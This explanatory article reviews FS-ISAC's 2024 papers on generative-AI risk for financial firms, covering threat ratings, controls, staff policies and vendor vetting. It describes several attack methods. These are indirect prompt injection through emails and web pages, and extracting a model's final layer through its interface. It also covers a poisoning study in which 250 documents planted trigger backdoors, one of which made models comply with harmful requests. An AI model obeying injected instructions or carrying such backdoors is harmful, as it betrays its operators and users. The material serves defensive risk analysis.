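# The FS-ISAC AI Risk Working Group and Its 2024 Papers on Generative AI

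## The working group, the six papers and their intended readers

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit organisation through which banks, insurers and other financial firms share information about cyber threats. On 15 February 2024 its AI Risk Working Group, a committee of staff from member firms and FS-ISAC, released six papers on the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The papers deal mostly with generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. Their main example is the large language model (LLM), a generative model trained mainly on text, like those behind ChatGPT. The papers describe how attackers can exploit such systems and how the systems can go wrong without an attack, and they recommend controls, meaning technical or organisational measures that lower a risk. They also offer principles for responsible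 use, sample rules for staff and a questionnaire for suppliers. In its announcement, FS-ISAC (2024) called them the first guidance of their kind "curated specifically for the financial services industry".

### FS-ISAC and its members

Information sharing and analysis centres grew out of Presidential Decision Directive 63, a US policy signed in 1998. It called on each sector of critical infrastructure to set up a body for exchanging information about cyber threats and vulnerabilities. The financial sector founded its centre in 1999. Electricity, communications and health care have their own.

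Such a centre collects and analyses threat information and sends the results to its members. An FS-ISAC alert describes a threat or vulnerability, gives its severity and recommends a remedy. FS-ISAC does not attribute data to a member without that member's permission, which is important to banks that do not want a breach made public. It also coordinates the sector during incidents and runs exercises. According to its *2023 Year in Review* (2023), FS-ISAC activated its incident playbook 28 times that year and held about 30 exercises.

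In February 2024 FS-ISAC reported that its member firms represented $100 trillion in assets in 75 countries. Banks, credit unions, insurers, broker-dealers, exchanges, payment companies and some of their suppliers can join. According to FS-ISAC's *Who we are*, the members elect the board of directors, which sets the organisation's direction.

FS-ISAC has no regulatory power to inspect a bank, fine it or order it to adopt a control, so a firm breaks no rule by ignoring the 2024 papers. Federal policy encouraged the voluntary creation of information sharing and analysis centres like FS-ISAC, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The centres were to gather and analyse information and share it within industry and between industry and government.

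### Origin and mission of the working group

FS-ISAC was already briefing executives on AI in June 2023 with its *Executive Risk Report* (2023), a short paper for chief executives and heads of compliance and security. The report describes malware disguised as ChatGPT and Midjourney, and ends with questions for internal discussion, including whether the firm's incident response plan has a scenario involving AI. It does not mention the working group. The group was established in 2023, according to the year-end review, and had published its first paper by September.

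That first paper was FS-ISAC's *Framework of an Acceptable Use Policy for External Generative AI* (2023). It had been public for about five months when FS-ISAC released five new papers alongside it in February 2024, making six. The framework mentions that a vendor risk subgroup was writing a questionnaire to help firms assess suppliers, which was released with the other papers in February.

*Financial Services and AI* (2024), the overview that accompanies the six papers, explains why FS-ISAC wanted such a group. Financial firms were already using AI in customer chatbots, fraud alerts and board reports, and criminals were using it against them. Governments and standards bodies had issued a great deal of guidance in about a year. The group set out to provide "additive resources" that would build on this guidance with what member firms knew from practice. Michael Silverman, FS-ISAC's vice president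 of strategy and innovation, described the method to Insurance Journal (2024) as "taking our best practices, our experiences, our knowledge, and putting it all together", with insights from other papers added. Much of the advice therefore rests on practitioners' judgement, which is better evidence of what large firms do than of what works.

The group's mission statement appears at the front of FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), the longest of the papers. Its general aim is to recommend practical ways of handling the threats, risks and controls of generative AI. Four objectives follow:

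- to survey and document existing frameworks for AI threats, risks and controls, with a focus on generative AI;
- to identify gaps in those frameworks and ways to improve them;
- to influence improvements to industry frameworks and security tools;
- to standardise a taxonomy (a classified list) of generative AI threats for the financial sector.

The group could meet the first two objectives by writing, but the other two depend on standards bodies and toolmakers taking up its suggestions and on financial firms adopting its terms. A second, looser mission statement, in FS-ISAC's *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024), refers to cybersecurity threats and the risks of AI in general and does not mention a taxonomy.

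### Who wrote the papers

Benjamin Dynkin, an executive director at Wells Fargo, chaired the group. Hiranmayi Palanki, a principal engineer at American Express, was vice chair. Silverman represented FS-ISAC. He and Dynkin are the only people on every contributor list.

Every paper except the acceptable use framework has such a list. Together the lists contain 24 names. Twenty-one of these people worked at 16 financial companies, two worked at FS-ISAC, and one is listed without an employer. The companies include large banks such as Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, PNC and Japan's MUFG, as well as much smaller regional banks such as NBT Bancorp, Stellar Bank, Bank of Hope and FirstBank. Mastercard and American Express run card networks, CME Group runs derivatives exchanges, and Aflac, Principal Financial and TIAA sell insurance or retirement products. All the companies except MUFG are American,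 which is a narrow base for an organisation with members in 75 countries.

The spread is also uneven from paper to paper. FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) has the longest list, with 14 names, and includes three of the four regional banks. This makes sense because a regional bank is more likely to buy generative AI than to build it. *Adversarial AI Frameworks* contains the taxonomy meant for the whole sector, and FS-ISAC calls it the foundation for the other five papers. It lists five contributors, none from a small firm. Four came from American Express, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, and the fifth was Silverman.

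No regulator, AI developer or consumer group is on any of the lists, although the references include work by regulators and developers. FS-ISAC's *Responsible AI Principles* (2024), for instance, cites the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk and training courses from Microsoft and Google. The absence of consumer groups is more serious, because that paper discusses biased mortgage decisions and customers whom an AI model has refused a loan. The absence of AI developers may even be an advantage for the supplier questionnaire, because the firms that would be asking the questions wrote them.

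The contributors did not write on behalf of their companies, so Dynkin's role is not evidence that Wells Fargo follows the advice. The vendor guide and *Responsible AI Principles* both carry a notice that the contributors' views are not necessarily those of their employers. *Adversarial AI Frameworks* has a broader and rather odd notice that the views may not be those of the writers either.

The leadership has since changed. FS-ISAC's *The Future State of Generative AI* (2025) names Chris Budd of Deutsche Bank and Pam Simpson of TD Bank as co-chairs, with Dynkin still among the contributors.

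### The six papers and their readers

FS-ISAC sorts the papers into two groups of three, one on cybersecurity and one on policy and implementation. A seventh document, the overview, summarises the six papers, picks out a few threats to deal with first and lists in a table the business functions each paper is meant for. The first three papers in the list below belong to the cybersecurity group.

- *Adversarial AI Frameworks* classifies the threats that generative AI creates or faces and matches controls to them. Readers: cybersecurity, software engineering and information technology.
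- FS-ISAC's *Building AI Into Cyber Defense* (2024) covers uses of AI in a firm's own defences, such as spotting abnormal network traffic. Readers: cybersecurity.
- *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* describes attacks such as phishing and deepfakes, along with accidental harms, and suggests countermeasures. Readers: cybersecurity, fraud, legal and customer service.
- *Responsible AI Principles* sets out principles on matters such as privacy, fairness and explainability. Readers: executive leadership, legal, human resources, customer service, software engineering, the data privacy office and information technology.
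- *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* explains how to vet suppliers of generative AI. Readers: procurement, information technology and the data privacy office.
- *Framework of an Acceptable Use Policy* supplies sample rules, in a permissive and a stringent version, for staff who use outside services such as ChatGPT. Readers: executive leadership, legal, human resources, the data privacy office and information technology.

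The vendor guide is an instruction manual for the Microsoft Excel workbook that comes with it and contains the questionnaires. FS-ISAC uses two names for the guide, and calls it the *Generative AI Vendor Evaluation and Qualitative Risk Assessment* in the overview and the press release.

The table assigns the papers a wide audience for a cybersecurity organisation. It lists information technology staff as readers of four of the six, and lawyers and privacy officers as readers of three each. But some assignments do not fit the papers. The table does not list cybersecurity staff as readers of *Responsible AI Principles*, although the group writes there that it wants to help "the financial services cyber community" make sound decisions. It assigns the vendor guide to procurement, but the guide's text is for third-party risk management teams, which vet and monitor a firm's suppliers and are separate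 from procurement in many banks. The table also has no entry for compliance or for model risk management, the function that checks the models a bank relies on.

Anyone may read the papers, whether or not their employer is a member of FS-ISAC. Most are marked TLP WHITE under the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code for how far a recipient may share information. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* restricts RED information to its original recipients. AMBER information may go to colleagues who need it and to certain service providers, and GREEN may circulate among members and trusted partners but not in public. WHITE information may be shared freely, subject to copyright, so the papers were open to small firms outside FS-ISAC and to the suppliers who would have to answer the questionnaire.

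FS-ISAC also warns that the documents are "point-in-time views", meaning that they describe AI as it stood when the group wrote, and promises updates. Dynkin used the same phrase in the press release. The oldest of the six, the September 2023 framework, was already out of date in one detail by the February release. It gives Google's Bard as an example of an external service, but Google had renamed Bard Gemini a week earlier.

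### The guidance behind the papers and the gap for finance

The group drew on a large body of existing guidance. Two of its main sources come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a general guide to managing AI risks in any organisation, and its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. The group also used the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks the most serious security weaknesses in software built on language models, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The vendor guide describes the order's effects as "yet to be seen". President Trump has since revoked the order (caption in ABA Banking Journal, *FS-ISAC releases guidance for implementing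 AI solutions*, 2025).

Of these, only the executive order was an act of government, and none dealt specifically with finance. The vendor guide is the paper most grounded in financial supervision. Its contributors consulted the examination handbook of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of US bank regulators, and the regulators' 2023 guidance on managing relationships with third parties.

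*Adversarial AI Frameworks* says that many existing frameworks fail to convey the breadth of the threats, and it compares the group's work with NIST's Risk Management Framework on eight points. The group claims an advantage in its treatment of hallucinations (false information that a model presents as fact), deepfakes, models that handle images or sound as well as text, and the security of copilots, the AI assistants built into office and programming software. On the software supply chain, it proposes that firms keep an inventory of the components in an LLM. On privacy, it calls NIST's approach "academic" and its own controls pragmatic.

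The comparison deserves some caution. The group was assessing its own work, which it calls "all encompassing" on cryptography and the security of software interfaces, one page before it acknowledges that the taxonomy cannot cover every threat. It also chose the Risk Management Framework for the comparison, although NIST's attack taxonomy is much closer in subject.

Almost nothing in the comparison is specific to finance. Hospitals and law firms have the same trouble with copilots and hallucinations, and the group describes the paper as "sufficiently sector-agnostic" to benefit other sectors. The gap it identified was mainly a lack of guidance on generative AI, which was then new to everyone. The financial content is in the vendor guide's use of banking supervision and in worked examples, such as a credit-scoring model without documentation or a trader who cannot justify an AI-based trade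 to a client.

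## Threats, risk ratings and controls

### How the taxonomy and the ratings work

Most of FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* is a taxonomy that the working group wanted the financial sector to adopt. It begins by defining fifteen threats. The group treats twelve of them as new with generative AI, including hallucination, prompt injection (input that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions), poisoning (tampering with a model or its training data) and model theft. The other three are existing cyber threats that also affect AI systems: data leakage, weaknesses in the software supply chain, and denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system until it slows down or stops.

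The division is loose, since researchers had published on poisoning and model theft by 2017, and the group notes that bias, another of its twelve, is not unique to generative AI. This matters little because the risk ratings later in the paper don't use the division.

About thirty pages of diagrams then divide the threats into types. Hallucinations, for example, are sorted by whether the false statement contradicts known facts, the user's input or something the model wrote earlier. Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker is usually the person using the model, or indirect, where the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model later reads for somebody else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat. It works because a model that reads outside text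 has no firm boundary between material to process and instructions to follow. A bank whose assistant summarises incoming email is therefore exposed to attacks from outside senders as well as from its own users.

The ratings appear on pages 42 to 50, in 18 table rows. Each row names a threat, lists known weaknesses, recommends controls and gives a rating of low, medium or high. Most of the entries for threats and weaknesses are codes from public catalogues. CWE lists software weaknesses and CAPEC lists attack patterns. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains both, also runs ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and ATLAS, its counterpart for AI. The OWASP codes refer to OWASP's top-ten lists. Security teams already use such codes in their tools and records, so a bank can add a new threat without creating a new classification system. The codes sometimes fit the threats only approximately.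 Prompt injection, for instance, has the codes for code injection, an older attack on ordinary software.

The rating is for inherent risk, the risk a threat poses before a firm applies its controls. The firm has to work out the residual risk, which is what remains afterwards, and the paper gives no formula for doing so. The group declines to recommend an acceptable level of residual risk because that depends on the use. In practice, a bank would pick the rows that apply to a planned system, compare the recommended controls with the ones it has, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An assistant that answers staff questions about holiday rules and one that can move money may start from the same rating for prompt injection, but their residual risks will be very different.

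The ratings are hard to check. A risk matrix on page 51 combines likelihood with exposure, but the rows give only the resulting rating and usually a short reason, not the two values. A reader cannot tell whether "low" means that an event is rare or that it would do little harm.

Some ratings also include the effect of controls. The group rates hallucination as medium risk without fact-checking and low risk with it, and fact-checking is also the first control listed in the same row. A bank that started from the "low" rating and then reduced it further because it fact-checks would count that control twice.

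### Prompt injection, data exposure and where the model runs

For some threats, the rating depends on who hosts the model. The group rates prompt injection medium for models that a third party manages, because it assumes the supplier will patch weaknesses quickly. It rates the same threat high for open-source models that a firm runs on its own premises, because these lack built-in defences. The recommended controls include filtering hostile prompts, limiting access by role, regularly testing the system with simulated attacks, and requiring a user's approval before the model carries out a task.

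Exposure of sensitive data has the opposite pattern. The rating is medium for an open-source model run in-house but high for a third-party model that several organisations share, because the bank's prompts leave the bank and may stay in the supplier's storage. The controls protect the data by blocking prompts that contain sensitive details, replacing account numbers and names with stand-ins, keeping no record of prompts, or encrypting the record with keys that the bank holds.

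Five of the 18 rows vary with hosting in this way.

| Threat | Third-party model | Open-source model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Medium | High |
| Toxic or biased output | Medium | High |
| Exposure of sensitive data or intellectual property | High | Medium |
| Leakage of personal data | High | Medium |
| Tampering with messages to and from the model | Medium | Low |

The group recommends running the model in-house as one control for data exposure. Doing so lowers a bank's rating for that threat but raises its rating for prompt injection, so neither way of hosting is safer on every count. The two threats also overlap, because the taxonomy lists prompt injection as one way of extracting data. An in-house model with access to customer records and weak defences can still leak those records to anyone who manages to get instructions into its input.

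The choice therefore depends on the system. On these ratings, a tool that helps a few employees read confidential deal documents is a good candidate for in-house hosting, while a public chatbot without access to accounts may be better protected by a supplier's defences. The group recommends a dedicated model over a shared one where feasible, but does not rate a dedicated model hosted by a supplier, which might be the best compromise for many banks.

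### Threats beyond the bank's own models

*Adversarial AI Frameworks* is mostly about the AI systems a firm runs or buys. FS-ISAC's *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* has no ratings and focuses more on criminals who use AI, accidents, and events outside the firm.

The paper is fairly cautious about AI's role in phishing. Security specialists at the time thought that attackers were still experimenting and that most real use of AI was for social engineering, or tricking people into handing over money or access. Evidence was limited, and the paper cites one phishing campaign that AI detectors rated 71% likely to have involved generative AI. The group was also skeptical of the criminal chatbots then on sale, such as FraudGPT, which it thought probably just passed requests to legitimate models. AI-written malicious code has advanced considerably since then.

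The group's advice on deepfakes (counterfeit video, audio or photographs) is based on the limits of detection software. A detector usually handles only one medium, and a bank cannot test it properly without a supply of new deepfakes. An attacker who owns the same detector can adjust a fake until it passes. The group therefore tells firms to buy detection software where it would help most and otherwise to rely on awareness and established procedures. It also suggests rehearsing a disinformation attack, such as a fake video, released after a data breach, of a bank's security chief ranting about its security. The advice to rely on procedures should last longer than any product recommendation, since a procedure such as calling back on a known number works even when nobody can spot the fake.

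The working group points out that a developer cannot simply delete poisoned data from a trained model, which firms may overlook when buying one. The only sure remedy is to retrain the whole model, which is expensive, so the group advises firms to find out where training data came from, who checked it and which version they have.

To counter hallucinations, the group suggests having several models debate an answer, using a second model to check the first, or checking doubtful statements against a web search. It supports the last idea with figures from *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023). The method in that paper finds passages where the model assigned low probabilities to its own words, checks them and corrects errors before the model continues writing. In a test on writing articles, it cut GPT-3.5's average hallucination rate from 47.5% to 14.5%. It caught about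 88% of hallucinations and fixed 57.6% of those it caught.

These rates come from one early model (text-davinci-003) and one kind of task, so a bank should not expect either from a current system. The general approach is still in use. According to *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the research, most methods still check what a model produces and do not diagnose the internal causes.

The paper warns that a model trained on historical data can learn the prejudices in it and put a lender in breach of fair-lending rules. It recommends testing for bias before release and leaving characteristics that often cause bias out of the training data. Leaving them out gives only limited protection, because a model can often infer a missing characteristic from others, such as an address.

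The legal and geopolitical parts cover risks that a security team cannot filter out. A new law could force a firm to replace an application it has built, and customers might object to a bank training models on their conversations. Tension over Taiwan, where TSMC makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could limit access to computing power. A government could also ban a foreign supplier's technology, as the United States did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. The remedies are the usual recovery plans, spare capacity and trusted sources.

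From all this material FS-ISAC selects four priorities in its overview paper, on the basis of how probable or widespread they are:

- deepfakes that impersonate executives, employees or customers;
- employees' own use of generative AI, which can put a customer's personal data or another firm's code in the wrong place;
- phishing messages without the spelling mistakes that staff have learned to look for;
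- proprietary, copyrighted or erroneous information in a model's output.

For phishing, the overview recommends judging a message by behaviour, for example by asking whether the chief executive would make such a request. The priorities only partly follow the ratings. Among them, deepfakes and AI-assisted social engineering are rated high, but hallucination is rated medium at most and employee use has no row of its own. Insecure plug-ins and copilots are rated high but are not priorities, and neither is prompt injection. The selection makes sense if few banks had yet connected a language model to anything important, since all of them were already exposed to employees using ChatGPT and criminals sending email. It is less useful for a bank whose models now read outside documents and act on them.

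### Two low ratings and the later evidence

The group rated model theft low because it knew of no public incident or published research demonstrating the theft of a large language model. That claim was too broad even in February 2024. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions work from 2023 in which researchers stole a language model's decoding algorithm, the procedure for choosing each next word. But no one had yet published a way to extract exact parameters from a large commercial model through its ordinary interface.

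A month later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they had recovered the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The attack uses linear algebra. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a list of *h* numbers. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix to produce a much longer list, with one score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The longer list can vary in only *h* independent ways, so someone who collects more than *h* of these longer lists can work out *h*, and then the matrix itself up to a change of coordinates. The value of *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The researchers estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

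OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The result disproved the group's stated reason, but it did not show that stealing an entire model was easy, because the final layer is a small part of a model and a thief could not run a copy with it alone.

The reports from 2026 concern distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese firms. It names six companies, including Alibaba, and describes the extraction of billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024.

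Whether this is theft depends partly on the definition. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which laboratories use on their own models, but the company objects when competitors use it in breach of Anthropic's terms. FS-ISAC's definition is broad enough to include it, since page 25 of *Adversarial AI Frameworks* lists querying a model and using the responses to build a replica as a form of model theft.

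The accusations come from a competitor and from the government of a rival state. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). Still, it would no longer be accurate to say that there are no publicly known incidents.

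A low rating may still be right for many banks, but for a different reason. The victims in these cases are AI developers, and a bank that rents a model has no model to lose. A bank that has trained one on its own data, perhaps to detect fraud, has more to lose. Banks that build on Chinese open models face a different problem, because a US restriction on those models would be the kind of geopolitical shock that *Combating Threats* describes.

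The group rated poisoned training data a low risk for third-party models because detecting the poison "may be computationally infeasible", and a medium risk for models that have had fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The reason for the low rating is strange, because a threat is more worrying if nobody can detect it. The source the group cites, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off, so that a customer cannot find it, which is a reason to be cautious about suppliers. The group's paper is also inconsistent, because it rates the software supply chain a high risk partly on account of poisoned data in open-source models.

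A better argument for "low" at the time was that earlier studies had assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic quantity of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, intended to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 created the backdoor in models of every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models.

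The experiment has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a commercial model, and gibberish output is more a nuisance than a means of fraud. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. But Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. In those tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A large clean dataset therefore gives a bank little protection, and the group's advice to restrict who can alter fine-tuning data looks sound. Medium would be a more defensible rating for third-party models as well.

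### Drafting faults

A paper that sets out to standardise a sector's vocabulary needs reliable definitions, and several in *Adversarial AI Frameworks* are wrong. Most look like copying errors. These are the ones that could mislead someone using the paper:

- On page 21, the definitions of quick code generation and code obfuscation repeat those of misinformation and disinformation from page 19, so neither term has a usable definition.
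- On page 24, model inversion appears as a type of poisoning. It is a way of inferring private data from a model's answers and does not alter the model. Page 36 lists it correctly under data leakage.
- On page 30, the definition of excessive agency repeats that of model theft. The correct one, on page 5, is about giving a model too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy.
- On page 32, the definitions of licence violations and vulnerable open-source components have changed places. A bank would normally send the first problem to its lawyers and the second to its security team.
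- On page 47, the row for AI-generated malicious code carries the codes for phishing, copied from the row above.

The error on page 47 is the most troublesome in practice. A team that copied the codes into its records would file malicious code as phishing and could look up the wrong countermeasures. The controls in that row are correct, so a person reading the page would probably notice the mismatch, but software that imports the codes would not detect it.

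Other faults are cosmetic. A caption about automation bias appears above definitions of unethical data on page 31, and the risk matrix uses "moderate" where the rows use "medium".

*Combating Threats* attributes both the graphic on indirect prompt injection (page 5) and the hallucination study (page 9) to Cornell University. The graphic comes from Greshake and colleagues, who worked at Saarland University, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the company sequire technology, all in Germany. The online listing for the hallucination study, by Varshney and colleagues, gives no affiliations for its five authors. The group probably assumed that the researchers worked at Cornell because both papers are on arXiv, a repository of research papers whose pages carry Cornell's name at the top. The mistake does not affect the findings, and the links in the paper's references lead to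 the right studies.

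## Principles, staff use and the choice of vendors

### Six principles and a rejected loan

The taxonomy and ratings deal with what can go wrong. FS-ISAC's *Responsible AI Principles* is about how a firm should behave when it builds or uses AI, and it is the most general of the six papers. Its summary refers to "five principles" and then lists six, each of which has its own chapter. In brief, the group recommends the following:

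- **Safety and security:** test systems against misuse, and keep clean copies of models and training data in case an attacker corrupts them.
- **Explainability:** give reasons that the people affected can follow, and check often that those reasons are still accurate.
- **Privacy:** keep personal information out of a system by default and make exceptions where it needs the data.
- **Fairness:** measure bias during training and audit the system regularly afterwards.
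- **Reliability:** set the pass mark before testing, then watch for drift, meaning a gradual departure from the expected behaviour.
- **Accountability:** name an owner for every system and keep an inventory of all the AI in use.

Short cases show how firms can apply the principles. In one, a credit union customer is angry that an AI model has rejected a loan application. The group suggests telling customers that a model was involved, explaining the decision and letting them ask for a human to reconsider it "as appropriate".

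To explain the refusal, the credit union has to know which facts about the applicant counted against them. Feature importance analysis, one of the methods in the explainability chapter, estimates how much each input, such as income or existing debt, affected the result. The human reviewer needs the authority to overrule the model. Somebody should also look for patterns across many refusals, because decades of past mortgage decisions may contain unfair ones, according to the fairness chapter. Although the group's advice uses the word "consider", American lenders already have to give rejected applicants the specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The human review goes beyond what that law requires.

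The paper tells firms to define acceptable levels of bias and to use fairness metrics, but it names no metric and sets no thresholds. The group's stated reason is that the field is changing, so "simple directives" would probably be less useful than established principles that most people accept. This approach is reasonable in a paper for insurers and exchanges as well as banks. But two lenders could both follow the paper while one tolerated a gap in approval rates five times as large as the other's. Common measures of fairness can also conflict mathematically, so the choice of metric may decide whether a model passes.

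The paper also does not rank the principles, which sometimes conflict. In another case, a bank cannot explain to a customer why its AI blocked a transaction as fraudulent. The paper suggests logging the data and fraud rules behind each decision. An auditor should see this log, but showing it to a customer who disputes a block could reveal the rules to a fraudster.

The accountability chapter would be the hardest for a small firm to follow. It calls for an ethics committee, an AI governance team and an ethics response team, and for review of decisions at local, regional and corporate levels. At a small credit union, like the one in the loan case, the same few people would probably sit on all three groups.

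### Rules for staff who use outside tools

FS-ISAC's acceptable use framework supplies sample rules for specific situations, such as an employee deciding whether to paste a client's email into ChatGPT. It treats free and paid services alike and applies to both personal and company devices.

The argument for blocking these services is that they are new and nobody has tested or vetted them properly. The argument for allowing them is that employees will find ways around a block, so training them is more productive and more secure. The framework has sample text for both policies and does not choose between them. FS-ISAC's later overview leans towards allowing the tools because a ban can drive employees to outside tools that carry greater threats.

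In the table, the first three rows concern data that employees send to a tool and the other three concern what they get back.

| Subject | Permissive text | Stringent text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Employees consider how sensitive the material is, strip out company references and limit or disguise personal data | Employees share no internal intellectual property, personal data or regulated data |
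| Access | All employees may use approved tools on company devices and log in with a work email address | Nobody may use the tools from a company device or log in with a work email address |
| Monitoring | The company has the right to monitor use and may check occasionally | The company will monitor use |
| Accuracy | The company strongly encourages employees to check output by hand | Employees must check output and must not use it if they have doubts |
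| Output in an employee's name | Employees may use it in emails and personnel documents, but it stands for them | Employees may not use it for internal documents or external messages |
| Attribution | Employees credit the tool where its terms require it | The same, and the company blocks or limits tools that require credit |

The confidentiality rules are based on how services worked in 2023. Most used customers' queries for further training, and they might also store queries, which hackers could later steal. Business contracts now commonly rule out training on a customer's data, so the decision to treat free and paid versions alike is outdated. But a footnote in the stringent text lets a firm relax the ban on personal data if it holds the keys to its data at the service. The permissive text needs editing before use, because one passage lets employees limit or disguise personal data and another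 tells them to remove it.

On accuracy, the framework gives the example of an IT administrator who follows wrong instructions and loses data. It also describes a manager short of time who has AI write an employee's appraisal. The group expects the employee's complaint to succeed because no human wrote the appraisal. Attribution matters most for programmers, since a coding tool may reproduce open-source code under a licence the firm does not allow. The group did not consider AI detectors dependable enough to show whether an employee's work was original, so these rules rely heavily on honesty.

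The stringent version's access rule has a weakness, because an employee who cannot use ChatGPT on a work laptop can still use it on a personal phone. The policy forbids sharing company data there too, but the firm can do little of the monitoring it promises on a device it does not control. A firm could reasonably combine the two versions by allowing a few approved tools on company devices and applying the stringent version's rules on confidentiality and accuracy. Neither version has rules for tools that act on an employee's behalf, for instance by sending email.

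### AI in a firm's own defences

FS-ISAC's *Building AI Into Cyber Defense* is the most optimistic of the papers. It lists 14 uses of AI for security teams, most of which involve spotting anomalies, making sense of long documents or finding information.

Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever does not fit. One of the methods the paper names, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual record tends to be separated from the rest after fewer splits than an ordinary one. A bank can use anomaly detection to flag unusual network traffic, access requests that don't match a person's job, or large transfers to new accounts.

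The difficulty is false alarms. On a network with a million events a day, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand produces about 1,000 false alarms daily. The group recommends tuning the model to filter these out, though the paper mistakenly says that false positives can "increase" the signal-to-noise ratio, when they lower it.

Generative AI is more useful for working with documents. It can extract the details of an attack from a threat report and turn them into a search of the firm's own logs. When a new industry standard appears, software that compares texts by meaning can find the corresponding internal policies. An analyst who does not know a database language can ask a question in plain English and have the system write the query. Assistants can also answer colleagues' routine security questions, which take up much of a security team's time.

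The group advises firms to treat AI output as a recommendation and leave the action to a person. Its own list of uses is less strict, since it includes automating incident response and gives freezing a large transfer as an example of fraud detection. Speed matters in both cases because the money may be gone before anybody reads the recommendation, but the group does not discuss when an exception to its advice would be justified.

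The paper compares building with buying mainly in terms of data. A vendor's product trained on data from many customers covers more attacks than any one bank has experienced, and it may continue to learn as the bank uses it. Learning from customers in this way can also expose the bank's internal data. A product trained only on public material avoids that risk but lacks information about the bank's network and policies. Such a product is good enough for following security news, but a task that depends on the wording of internal policies may need a custom system. The comparison leaves out cost and staffing, which would probably decide the choice for a small bank.

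For either choice, the group recommends a data firewall between users and the model. The firewall replaces personal information with placeholders before a prompt reaches the model and restores it in the answer. The group also expects the firewall to stop prompt injection, which is optimistic because no filter can recognise every hostile instruction in ordinary text.

The paper ends with two designs for handling security alerts. In the first, a single large model takes in every alert and recommends an action. In the second, ordinary rules sort the alerts by type and remove duplicates, and a separate, smaller model then handles each type. Mistakes are easier to trace in the second design because each model handles a narrower task. The group tells firms to ask vendors how their products are designed, which is one purpose of a due diligence questionnaire.

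### The vendor workbook, step by step

The workbook that accompanies FS-ISAC's vendor guide adds questions about generative AI to a firm's existing third-party risk management. A risk manager works through five steps:

1. Enter the vendor's details.
2. Score the proposed purchase from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) in five domains: the firm's use case, business integration, use of confidential data, business resiliency and potential for exposure. The highest score sets the due diligence plan, which is the set of questions for the vendor.
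3. Review the questions for internal stakeholders, such as the department that wants the product. This questionnaire is optional, and a firm may send it out before step 2 to help with the scoring.
4. Review the questions for the vendor, adding or removing any of them.
5. Review a list of further considerations, such as model risk and federal guidance, for the final report.

The firm then sends the questionnaires, and the workbook gathers the scores and answers into a report that the firm can save as a PDF. The guide suggests hiding the other worksheets before sending the file to a vendor but warns that hiding is not a security control. A vendor can unhide a worksheet in a few clicks, so a bank that wants to keep its scores private should remove them from the copy it sends.

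The vendor's questions fall into seven categories:

- general questions about the product;
- how the vendor protects, stores and deletes data;
- how it trains, tests and maintains the model;
- information security;
- how the product connects to the firm's own systems;
- "Nth party" risk, which comes from the vendor's own suppliers and their suppliers in turn;
- compliance with laws and regulations.

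Each level includes the questions from the levels below it.

| Plan | Intended for | Questions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Lower-risk uses, mainly research or education | How the product uses generative AI, its underlying model, privacy notices, basic security, software connections, Nth parties |
| Level 2 | Output that feeds business processes, confidential company data in prompts, moderate regulatory scrutiny | Law and compliance, vulnerability management, model validation, vendor moderation |
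| Level 3 | Content for customers, critical processes, high regulatory risk | Data retention, change management, audits, security configuration, logs, data loss prevention, technology integration |

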